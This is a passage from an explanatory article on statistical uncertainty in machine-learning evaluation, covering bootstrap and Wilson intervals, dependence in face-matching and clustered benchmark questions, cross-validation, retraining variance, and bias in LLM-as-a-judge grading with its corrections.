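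With 10 images, the median coverage across combinations was close to 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for a bootstrap variant that corrects for bias and skew. The Wald interval performed poorly, and the Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was too high. The Wilson interval was meaningfully better than the bootstrap only below about 25 images, and with around 50 the percentile bootstrap's coverage reached about 94%. Very small test sets are of little use with any method, since the typical interval with 10 images was about 50 percentage points wide.

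These medians describe typical combinations, but coverage was much lower for some. André and colleagues identified 15 combinations where, with 50 images, the percentile bootstrap's coverage for accuracy was far below the rest. All 15 came from imbalanced datasets, in which some classes are much more common than others. The seven with the lowest coverage, between 57% and 69%, were on a set of skin images where 98% belonged to one class. The models in those seven were about 98% accurate.

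Rare errors explain these seven cases. A model with a 2% error rate makes no errors on 36% of 50-image test sets. The bootstrap interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which misses the true accuracy, so coverage cannot exceed 64%. Class imbalance makes such low error rates easy to reach, because a model that always gives the common answer is already right 98% of the time. But a model with the same error rate on a balanced dataset would have the same coverage, because accuracy depends only on how many answers are right. Seven of the other eight failures had the opposite problem. Their accuracy was only 10% to 19%, so correct answers were rare, and their coverage was 89% to 92%.

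André and colleagues list class imbalance among the problems that no interval method can fix. For accuracy, this seems too pessimistic. Calculated from the binomial probabilities, the Wilson interval for 50 images contains a true error rate of 2% about 92% of the time.

Their warning does hold for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Of the 23 failures on that measure, 13 came from the same skin images, with coverage between 8% and 50%. A random set of 50 such images contains on average one from the rare class. If there is exactly one, the model's accuracy on that class is either 0% or 100%, and redrawing the same image cannot produce a value in between. Collecting more images of the rare class fixes this.

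## Test items that are not independent

The standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) assumes that the n test items are independent. Many test sets break this assumption by reusing material, such as one photograph in hundreds of face comparisons or one passage for a dozen questions. When the shared material is hard to classify, the classifier makes several errors at once. The measured error rate then varies more from sample to sample than the formula predicts, so the interval is too narrow, even on a large test set with many errors.

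### Two face matchers with the same error rate

Test items were not independent in the simulation by Fogliato and colleagues in which three of six interval methods pointed to a false winner. A face matcher can make two kinds of error. The false accept rate is the share of "impostor" comparisons, between photographs of different people, that the matcher declares a match. The false reject rate is the share of "genuine" comparisons, between two photographs of the same person, that it fails to match.

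The simulated data had 50 people with five images each, and the matchers compared every image with every other. That gave 500 genuine comparisons and 30,625 impostor comparisons, and each of the 250 images appeared in 245 of the impostor comparisons. Matchers A and B both had a true false accept rate of 10%.

The naive Wilson interval, which treats all 30,625 comparisons as independent, suggested that A was worse than B. So did two resampling methods, the subsets bootstrap and the two-level bootstrap. The vertex bootstrap, the double-or-nothing bootstrap and a Wilson interval adjusted for dependence did not.

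### Why the comparisons are dependent

Some people look like many others, so a matcher mistakes them for someone else more often than average. If a sample of 50 people happens to include several of them, the false accept rate rises across thousands of comparisons.

Let G be the number of people, and let Y₁₂ be the share of false accepts in the comparisons between persons 1 and 2. Fogliato and colleagues give the variance of the measured false accept rate when everyone has the same number of images:

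Var = [2 / (G(G − 1))] × Var(Y₁₂) + [4(G − 2) / (G(G − 1))] × Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃)

The first term would be the whole variance if all pairs were independent. The second arises because two pairs can share a person, as (1, 2) and (1, 3) do. The covariance equals the variance, across people, of the rate at which the matcher wrongly matches a person with a random stranger. With 50 people, the multiplier on the covariance is 96 times that on the first term, so even slight dependence matters.

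Suppose this personal rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The covariance is then 0.05², or 0.0025, and the second term makes up about 97% of the total variance. The standard error is 1.4 points, while the naive formula gives 0.17 points. If the equally accurate matchers A and B were tested on separate groups of 50 people, their naive intervals would fail to overlap in about 74% of tests.

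The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of items. It is the number of independent comparisons that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / Var

The effective sample size in this example is about 440, not 30,625. The adjusted Wilson interval uses this number in place of n in the usual Wilson formula, and for a measured rate of 10% it runs from 7.5% to 13.1%. Fogliato and colleagues never let the effective sample size fall below G/2, because G people can always form G/2 pairs with nobody in common.

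The analyst has to estimate both terms from the data. To estimate the covariance, the analyst takes every pair of comparisons that share a person, multiplies their deviations from the overall rate, and averages the products. The jackknife, which recomputes the rate leaving out one person at a time, gives exactly the same estimate of the total variance.

The Wald interval printed in the paper omits a factor of 4 from the variance. It uses Cov/G, but the paper's proposition on large samples gives 4Cov/G. The printed interval is therefore half as wide as it should be, and its coverage drops to 67%. The adjusted Wilson interval uses the full variance and does not have this problem.

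### What each bootstrap leaves out

An ordinary bootstrap resamples individual comparisons, which treats them as independent. The four bootstraps in the simulation all resample people instead, and differ in how they weight a comparison between two people.

The subsets bootstrap draws 50 people with replacement and keeps all their comparisons with anyone in the original data. If it draws person 1 twice and person 2 once, comparisons between them get a weight of 1.5, the average of the two counts. The vertex bootstrap keeps only comparisons between people it has drawn, so the same comparisons get a weight of 2, the product of the counts. Averaging halves the fluctuation that each person contributes, which reduces the variance to a quarter.

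The two-level bootstrap starts like the subsets bootstrap, then redraws individual comparisons within each person's set. This adds some noise but does not restore the missing covariance. The double-or-nothing bootstrap gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability and weights each comparison by the product of its two people's weights.

The table shows how much of each variance term the methods reproduce when there are many people, following the bias formulas in the paper.

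| Method | What it redraws | Variance term | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | Nothing | At most all | None |
| Subsets bootstrap | People, with averaged weights | Half | A quarter |
| Two-level bootstrap | People, then single comparisons | Half, plus some noise | A quarter |
| Vertex bootstrap | People, with multiplied weights | Three times too much | All |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | People, with multiplied weights | Three times too much | All |
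| Adjusted Wilson | Nothing | All | All |

Subsets intervals are therefore between 0.5 and 0.71 times the proper width, depending on which term dominates. Their actual coverage is between 67% and 83%, according to the earlier width-ratio table. The vertex and double-or-nothing intervals can instead be too wide, by a factor of up to √3 (about 1.7), when the covariance is negligible.

These problems do not affect the false reject rate in the same way, because each genuine comparison involves only one person. Resampling people together with all their genuine comparisons reproduces the variance of the false reject rate almost exactly, and in this case the subsets bootstrap and the vertex bootstrap are the same method.

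### Coverage on simulated faces and mugshots

Fogliato and colleagues measured coverage by repeating the simulation up to 1,000 times for each setting. At a false accept rate of 1%, the adjusted Wilson, vertex and double-or-nothing intervals had coverage close to 95%, and the other three fell short. At 0.1%, the vertex and double-or-nothing intervals were too wide to be useful, because the overcounted variance term had become the larger one. The adjusted Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%.

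The naive interval's coverage fell as the number of people rose from 5 to 100, so a bigger test set makes a false winner more likely. With G people, the number of comparisons grows with G², so the naive standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The true standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√G once the covariance term dominates. In the example with a standard deviation of 5 points, the naive interval would contain the true rate about 41% of the time with 10 people, 19% with 50 and 9% with 200.

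Resampling fails at very low error rates, as it does with independent items, because many samples contain no errors. With a false reject rate of 0.1% and 500 genuine comparisons, at least 60% of samples contain no false rejections. As the number of people grows, the two multiplied-weight bootstraps' coverage of a low false accept rate is at first too low because errors are so scarce, then too high because of the overcounted term, and finally close to nominal.

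The team also used MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs of 65,000 people. They repeatedly drew 50 people, with up to 10 images each, and ran a public face-recognition model on the images. The two remaining bootstraps again had low coverage at a false accept rate of 0.01% and a false reject rate of 0.1%, where the adjusted Wilson interval did better. At a false reject rate of 1%, every method had low coverage, including the adjusted Wilson interval.

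They suggest two explanations. The theory assumes that different people are independent, but police photographs taken on the same day may share a camera, a background or lighting. The benchmark for judging coverage may also have been imprecise, because the true error rates had to be estimated from a limited number of photographs. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The pattern was the same on three other matching tasks (species in photographs, speakers in recordings and products in reviews) at a false accept rate of 1%. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the adjusted Wilson interval, accept the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps when errors are common relative to the sample size, and advise strongly against the other three. Raising the nominal level of a method that gives narrow intervals does not help, since in their simulations at low false accept rates, intervals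 with the same actual coverage had about the same width regardless of method.

Test designers who can run only a limited number of comparisons can also reduce the dependence by choosing ones that share as few people as possible. Adding people helps more than adding photographs of each person, and the interval for the false reject rate hardly narrows beyond 10 to 15 photographs per person.

### Later evidence from matching tests

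In real data, the size of the problem depends on the error rate. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured it on IJB-C, a standard face benchmark with 3,531 people and 15.6 million impostor comparisons. They resampled the people 1,000 times and computed the effective sample size for one face-recognition model.

| False accept rate | False accepts observed | Effective sample size | Independent false accepts this is worth |
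|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,563 | 1.21 million | 121 |
| 0.001% | 156 | 1.54 million | 15 |
| 0.0001% | 15 | 2.70 million | 2.7 |

At a false accept rate of 0.01%, the 15.6 million comparisons carry as much information as 1.2 million independent ones, so an interval that treats them all as independent is about 0.28 times the proper width and has only about 41% coverage. The effective sample size rises as false accepts become rarer, as Fogliato and colleagues' theory predicts, because two comparisons that share a person are seldom both wrong. Here it is about 680 times the G/2 minimum of 1,765.

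Researchers often publish IJB-C results at an error rate of 0.0001%. The 15 errors there satisfy a common rule of thumb that calls for at least 10, but they are worth fewer than three independent errors, so Dai and colleagues conclude that the benchmark cannot support results at that rate. The estimate of fewer than three comes from one model, and another model might confuse different people.

Larger test sets also make the problem worse outside face recognition. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, tested eight pretrained image models on matching images of birds, cars, clothes, landmarks and other objects. Operators of such systems pick a decision threshold from a labelled sample and want confidence that the false accept rate stays below a target. With a method that treats pairs as independent, the rate should exceed the target in at most 5% of samples. But the median share of samples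 above the target was 8% with up to 30 identities (each a single object or class) and 42% with 3,000 or more, and the worst case was 55%.

A bootstrap that redraws identities did much better when the sample was large enough that at least 10 false accepts were expected at the target rate. The median was 6% in that case, 21% when between one and 10 were expected, and 99% when fewer than one was expected. Khazem found that errors were spread more unevenly across identities at lower target rates in all eight combinations of dataset and model examined.

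Some comparisons still resample pairs. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), which evaluates biometric matchers, reports that two face matchers swap ranks when they are compared at strict thresholds instead of over all thresholds. It computes its intervals by resampling pairs and acknowledges that this can understate the variance, "especially for the face ranking flip". Until someone resamples people instead, chance in sampling remains a possible explanation for the swap.

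### Questions that share a passage

In language-model tests, each question usually belongs to just one group, which makes the correction simpler. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster all right or all wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within clusters are unrelated, the products cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

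Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM asks the same math problems in several languages. The last two columns below are calculated from the ratios.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size | Actual coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
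|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 93% |

The number of questions is a poor guide to precision. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. If two equally good models each took a separate test like DROP, the overlap rule with ordinary intervals would wrongly pick a winner about 36% of the time, compared with about 1% for tests like RACE-H. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow. These ratios apply to the models measured, and a model whose errors cluster less would have smaller ones.

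A shortcut called the design effect gives a good approximation when the clusters are of similar size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose classifiers A and B both have a true error rate of 10%, and each answers a separate set of 1,000 questions, in 100 clusters of 10 with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so each classifier's effective sample size is about 270. An analyst who ignores the clustering and tests the difference in error rates directly will find a statistically significant difference in about 31% of tests instead of 5%.

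The design effect can be much larger when a benchmark generates many questions from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) turns rules for maintaining industrial equipment into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. It asks separately about each set of conditions that can trigger a rule, so one rule can produce many questions. If each rule produced 20 questions with ρ = 0.5, the design effect would be 10.5, and the 6,690 questions would give about as much precision as 640 independent ones.

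### Several answers to one question

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so testers often ask each question several times. The extra answers reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but they do not add new questions. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then computing the standard error across those averages.

Miller gives the example of a model whose chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A single answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the model's randomness. With 100 questions and 10 answers each, the correct standard error is √((1/12 + 1/60)/100), or 3.2 points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, exactly half. Even unlimited answers per question would remove only the two-thirds of the variance that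 comes from the model's randomness.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. Answers to the same prompt were correlated (intraclass correlation 0.258), which gave a design effect of 5.90 and reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. This correction applies when comparing one set of prompts with another. Comparisons between models are more precise when the models all answer the same prompts, so widening the interval by the design effect would be a mistake. A paired test, with clustering where needed, is appropriate for those comparisons.

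When a test samples several answers to each prompt, it can also be unclear whether an error rate is per prompt or per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests that try to provoke harmful output, discusses the published results for Anthropic's Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported four prompts with a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, but dividing four by 1,640 would not give a rate per response, because a flagged prompt can have more than one harmful response. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were affected.

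### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate that tends to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard threshold of about 50 clusters from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. It gives a false positive rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 clusters.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated a text classifier whose accuracy averaged 90% but varied from writer to writer, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Samples contained 5 to 50 writers, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each. Intervals that used the effective sample size were still slightly too narrow. Multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)² to account for the small number of writers improved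 them. Here t is the cutoff from Student's t-distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are writers. The factor is 0.88 for 20 writers and 0.50 for 5.

With 20 writers and 30 texts each, this second correction raised the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval from 93.0% to 94.7%. The Wilson interval behaved similarly. The Wald interval's coverage stayed too low even after adjustment, because the classifier's errors were uncommon.

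Anglin also compared two ways of resampling. The cluster bootstrap resamples writers and keeps all their texts, while the hierarchical bootstrap then resamples the texts within each writer. With 30 texts per writer, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage and was below 90% with fewer than 20 writers. The hierarchical bootstrap reached 94.7% with 20 writers when Anglin added a made-up writer with one correctly classified text and one misclassified text. With only three texts per writer, its intervals were too wide, and the cluster bootstrap with the same addition had close to 95% coverage.

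An effective sample size is also uncertain. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, a dataset researchers can use to set a cutoff for a model's scores. The effective sample size is 812 when estimated with the design effect formula, and about 1,300 when estimated from how much the cutoff varies under repeated resampling. Both estimates are far below 25,028, so the partial solutions should not be treated as independent observations.

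### Finding the independent unit

The independent unit is whatever the test's designers sampled separately from the population. If they collected passages and then wrote questions about each, the unit is the passage. For MGSM, it is a mathematics problem with all its translations. When a test includes repeated answers to the same question, the unit is the question, and for face matching it is the person. Safety testers often write prompts by filling in templates, in which case the unit is the template.

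*GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that whether correlated items need to be clustered depends on how the data were sampled. Suppose an exam covers algebra and geometry, and a model is better at algebra. Its results within each topic are correlated, but if the claim is only about those two topics, every new version of the exam would include both. Chance plays no part in which topics appear, so there is no need to cluster by topic. If the designers had picked the two topics at random from fifty and wanted to make claims about all fifty, they would need to cluster by topic, and two clusters would be far too few.

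Whether an interval should account for related test items depends on the claim as well as the data. Anglin gives the example of a classifier for things therapists say. If researchers will use it only on the therapists in their existing collection, it can legitimately learn those therapists' habits, and the researchers need not treat the therapists as a sample. If they will use it on new therapists, the test should contain therapists who were not in the training data, and the interval should treat each therapist as a cluster.

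Test items can sometimes be clustered at more than one level. The police photographs in MORPH are grouped by person, but perhaps also by the day and place where they were taken. Clustering at the broader level allows for more kinds of dependence but leaves fewer clusters, which makes the standard error less reliable. An analyst can compute the interval at both levels. If the interval is much wider at the broader level, and there are enough clusters to trust it, clustering at the narrower level has probably missed some dependence. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, so that readers can see how many independent units a score is based on.

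## Intervals that leave out retraining or grading error

A confidence interval covers only the variation included in its calculation. The intervals so far allow for the choice of test items, but retraining and grading errors can also change which classifier leads. Retraining a classifier usually produces a slightly different one, and the grader can mark answers incorrectly. Adding test items doesn't reduce either problem.

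### Comparing classifiers or comparing training procedures

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) distinguishes a classifier, which labels items, from a learning algorithm, which turns training data into a classifier. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells needs the best classifier, because every instrument will contain the same one. If the product is an email program that learns what each user considers junk, the company needs the best learning algorithm, because each copy will train on different mail.

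Testing two trained classifiers on enough items shows whether those two are equally accurate. Finding out whether two training procedures are equally good also requires accounting for how the results would vary if the classifiers were retrained. Retraining could involve different training data or different random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights. A number called the random seed fixes those choices.

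Suppose two procedures both produce classifiers with an average true error rate of 10%, but individual classifiers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point. An analyst trains one classifier with each procedure, evaluates each on a separate set of items, and tests the difference directly, allowing only for the sampling of items. The difference is significant about 6% of the time with 100 items each, 18% with 1,000 and 57% with 10,000. With 10,000 items, most of these differences are real, because one of the two classifiers is slightly better. The false positive is the analyst's conclusion that one procedure is better.

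In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how the random seed affects classifiers' AUC on public tabular datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Changing only the seed reversed which of two algorithms looked better 10.4% of the time. The AUC of random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, typically had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds. Logistic regression gave the same result every time because its fitting method always reaches the same solution. Reporting only the best seed inflates the score. For random forests, it raised the AUC by 0.012 on average with five seeds and by 0.026 with 100.

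Rerunning training with new seeds shows how much results vary with the random choices, but not with the training data. For large datasets, Dietterich describes a design that covers both. The analyst sets aside one test set, divides the remaining data into several non-overlapping training sets, and trains each algorithm on each one.

### Dietterich's five tests

A small dataset doesn't have enough examples for that design, so researchers reuse the same examples for training and testing. Dietterich evaluated five statistical tests for comparing two learning algorithms in this situation.

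He first simulated two algorithms with equal overall error rates. Algorithm A was more accurate on one half of the population and B on the other half, so any sample with too many items from one half favoured one algorithm. He then used two real algorithms, the decision tree learner C4.5 and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on three tasks. To make their average accuracy equal, he damaged whichever was better on each task. Any difference a test detected was therefore a false positive.

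| Test | How it uses the data | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test (uses only items that exactly one classifier gets right) | One training run per algorithm | Never above 5% |
| Difference of two proportions | One training run per algorithm, with the two error rates treated as independent | Above 5% in some simulations, acceptable with the real algorithms |
| Resampled t test | Many random splits into training and test data | Far above 5% |
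| Cross-validated t test | Ten folds, each used once for testing | Acceptable in simulation, up to about 10% with the real algorithms |
| 5×2 cross-validated t test | Five random splits in half, with both halves used for training and testing | Acceptable, except in some simulations where error rates fluctuated widely |

The resampled t test was popular in machine learning at the time. Its false positive rate rises as the analyst adds more splits, because every split draws on the same small sample. If that sample happens to favour A, more splits only make the test more likely to find A's advantage significant.

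The 5×2 test was Dietterich's own proposal. The analyst splits the data in half at random, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. This gives two gaps in error rate, d₁ and d₂, with mean d̄ and estimated variance

s² = (d₁ − d̄)² + (d₂ − d̄)²

The analyst repeats this with five random splits and computes

t = (first gap from the first split) / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5)

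Under the null hypothesis, t approximately follows Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, so the 5% cutoff is 2.57. If the first gap is 3 points and the denominator is 1.5 points, t is 2.0 and the difference is not significant. Dietterich used a single gap in the numerator because, in his early experiments, averages over correlated folds were sometimes badly wrong. A drawback is that reordering the same five splits can change the result.

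The cross-validated t test had the most power, and Dietterich recommends it when missing a real difference would be worse than finding a false one. Otherwise he recommends the 5×2 test for algorithms that are fast enough to train ten times, and McNemar's test when only one training run is possible. None of the tests with acceptable false positive rates was powerful, and on a letter-recognition task they detected a difference of about 10 percentage points only about a third of the time.

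Dietterich calls these conclusions tentative because they come from two algorithms and three tasks. McNemar's test probably also did well because the test sets were small, about 100 items, so the noise from sampling items was much larger than the variation from retraining. In the example with a 1-point standard deviation, ignoring retraining raised the false positive rate only from 5% to 6% with 100 items. With 10,000 items, it would be unsafe to compare procedures using a single training run.

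### Why cross-validation intervals are too narrow

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k equal parts, trains on all but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this until each part has been the test set. To compute the usual interval, the analyst treats the k scores as independent and uses their standard deviation divided by √k as the standard error. But the training sets overlap. With five folds, any two share three-quarters of their examples.

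Dietterich gives an example of how scores from different folds become correlated. Suppose the data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another, and the analyst splits them into two folds. A nearest-neighbour classifier does badly in both runs if the whole small cluster lands in one fold, and well in both if that cluster is split evenly.

If every pair of fold scores has correlation ρ, the true variance of their average is larger than the usual estimate by a factor of

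(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With five folds and a correlation of 0.27, the true variance is 2.8 times the estimated variance, so the interval is about 1.7 times too narrow. Roth finds the same factor in real data. Better variance estimation cannot fully solve this, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for all distributions.

Roth measured coverage by setting aside half of each dataset and running five-fold cross-validation on the other half. An interval counted as correct if it contained the AUC measured on the held-out half. Over 1,833 datasets and three algorithms, nominal 95% intervals were correct 55% of the time. Replacing the cutoff of 1.96 with the t-distribution's 2.78, which allows for having only five scores, raised this to 70%. Coverage was about as low on large datasets as on small ones.

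Roth then compared six repairs and variants on 1,761 datasets, with three repetitions of cross-validation for each. The table leaves out one that performed identically to the Nadeau–Bengio correction.

| Interval | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error, cutoff 1.96 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Usual standard error, cutoff from the t-distribution | 74.6% | 71.5% |
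| Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping training sets | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bootstrap that repeats the whole cross-validation 500 times | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Standard deviation of the folds, not divided by √k | 87.4% | 86.5% |

With five folds, the Nadeau–Bengio correction makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. Leaving out the division by √5, as Roth recommends, makes it 2.2 times as large.

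Roth blames the bootstrap's failure on the instability of decision trees. Duplicated rows are another likely cause, because copies of one row can end up in both the training and the test data. In a separate experiment, Roth found that decision trees benefited more from such copies than five other algorithms did.

The 55% figure probably overstates how bad the intervals are, because the AUC on the other half of the data is also an estimate. If both estimates are equally precise, even a correct 95% interval around one contains the other only about 83% of the time. The 55% is still far below the roughly 83% expected from correct intervals. By the same reasoning, the widest interval in the table may already be wide enough.

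### When the grader makes mistakes

Researchers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. Let p now stand for the share of a system's answers that are truly right. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it passes, and its false positive rate, or false pass rate (FPR), is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The measured pass rate is then, on average,

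p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose systems A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of right answers from either one. It also passes 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers are more fluent. A's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%, and B's is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%.

| Answers graded per system | Typical 95% interval for A | Typical 95% interval for B | Chance that a direct test finds a significant gap |
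|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% ± 8.1 | 82% ± 7.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 78% ± 2.6 | 82% ± 2.4 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 78% ± 0.8 | 82% ± 0.8 | nearly 100% |

With 10,000 answers, the typical intervals are far apart and neither contains the true accuracy of 80%. Their widths are correct for the judge's pass rate, but people read them as intervals for accuracy.

A judge makes two equally accurate systems look different on average only if its error rates differ between them. If the error rates are the same, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so a tie remains a tie and real differences look smaller.

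Real judges do differ in this way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on benchmark questions with known answers. On mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points ahead by the known answers, but 4.6 points behind by one judge's scores and 3.8 points behind by another's, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. On biology, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

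Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found a similar failure using votes from people who compared answers by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The voters preferred Claude 49.6% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true rate in none of 1,000 random splits of the data. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the intervals nearly always contained it, because that judge's errors happened to cancel out.

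This problem does not show up in a judge's overall accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared judge prompts that gave different amounts of guidance. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8% across those prompts, while the judges' leniency score ranged from 52% to 81%.

### Changing the judge or the prompt

An analyst who uses a single judge with a single prompt cannot tell how much the scores depend on those choices. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, graded the same answers with several judges and several wordings of the prompt, then estimated how much of the variance came from each. In one application, three judges rated 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements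 about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but Messing varied only the phrasing, not the grading criteria.

In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones. If the corrected errors are right, the usual 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 44% to 64% of the time. Coverage gets worse with more data. In a simulation based on human comparisons of chatbots, intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000.

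Adding judges reduces the standard error more than repeating the same judge. On the safety benchmark, Messing projects that three judges with three prompt wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions for each judge would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

These results show how much scores would change with a different judge or prompt, not whether the judges are right. The simulation's "true" value was the average over all its judges and prompts. Averaging also doesn't remove errors the judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five judges made the same mistake in every confident error examined on two of the datasets.

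The corrected standard errors can also be too large for comparing two systems. If the same judge is equally strict with both, its strictness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The judge does affect the difference if it favours one system, and Messing's model does not yet separate out that effect.

A related problem affects agents, which get their instructions and tools from surrounding software called a harness. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The published intervals covered only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

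### Correcting the scores with human labels

To correct a judge's bias, people have to grade some of the same answers. These human-checked answers form a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening and solves the pass-rate formula for p:

p = (measured pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

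For A this gives (0.78 − 0.10)/0.85 = 80%, and for B (0.82 − 0.30)/0.65 = 80%, so the apparent difference in accuracy disappears. In practice, the analyst must estimate TPR and FPR from the calibration set, and the interval must include the error in those estimates. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies every error, so the interval becomes very wide when the judge is poor.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the calibration set and subtracts the difference from the judge's overall pass rate, without estimating TPR or FPR. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it with the judge's scores, giving them less weight when they agree poorly with the human labels.

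The table applies the variance formulas from Lee et al. and Chen et al. to systems A and B. For each system, the judge graded 1,000 answers, and both the judge and people graded another 200 chosen at random.

| Method | Standard error for A (points) | Standard error for B (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected and biased | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
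| Human labels alone | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| PPI | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The uncorrected scores have the smallest standard errors and are the only ones that produce a false winner. The Rogan–Gladen comparison is less precise than one using the 400 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited judge-graded answers, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time for Rogan–Gladen to be more precise than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between chatbots was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

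The loss can be severe when there are few labels. Chen and colleagues used 10% of their voting data, fewer than 50 votes per pair of models, as a calibration set. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, whose coverage was still close to 90%.

Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's TPR and FPR to be the same on the calibration set as on the test answers, but the share of right answers can differ. PPI and PPI++ require the calibration set to be representative of the test answers, so each new system needs its own human labels. When Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets that were easier or harder than the test set, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

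That advantage is a reason to estimate TPR and FPR once and reuse them for every system, but doing so can widen a false gap between systems. Pooling the calibration data for A and B would give both an FPR of about 20%. Their corrected scores would then be 77.3% and 82.7%, widening the false gap from 4 points to 5.3. Fiedler observed the same effect on real data, as in these results with Mistral Large as the judge.

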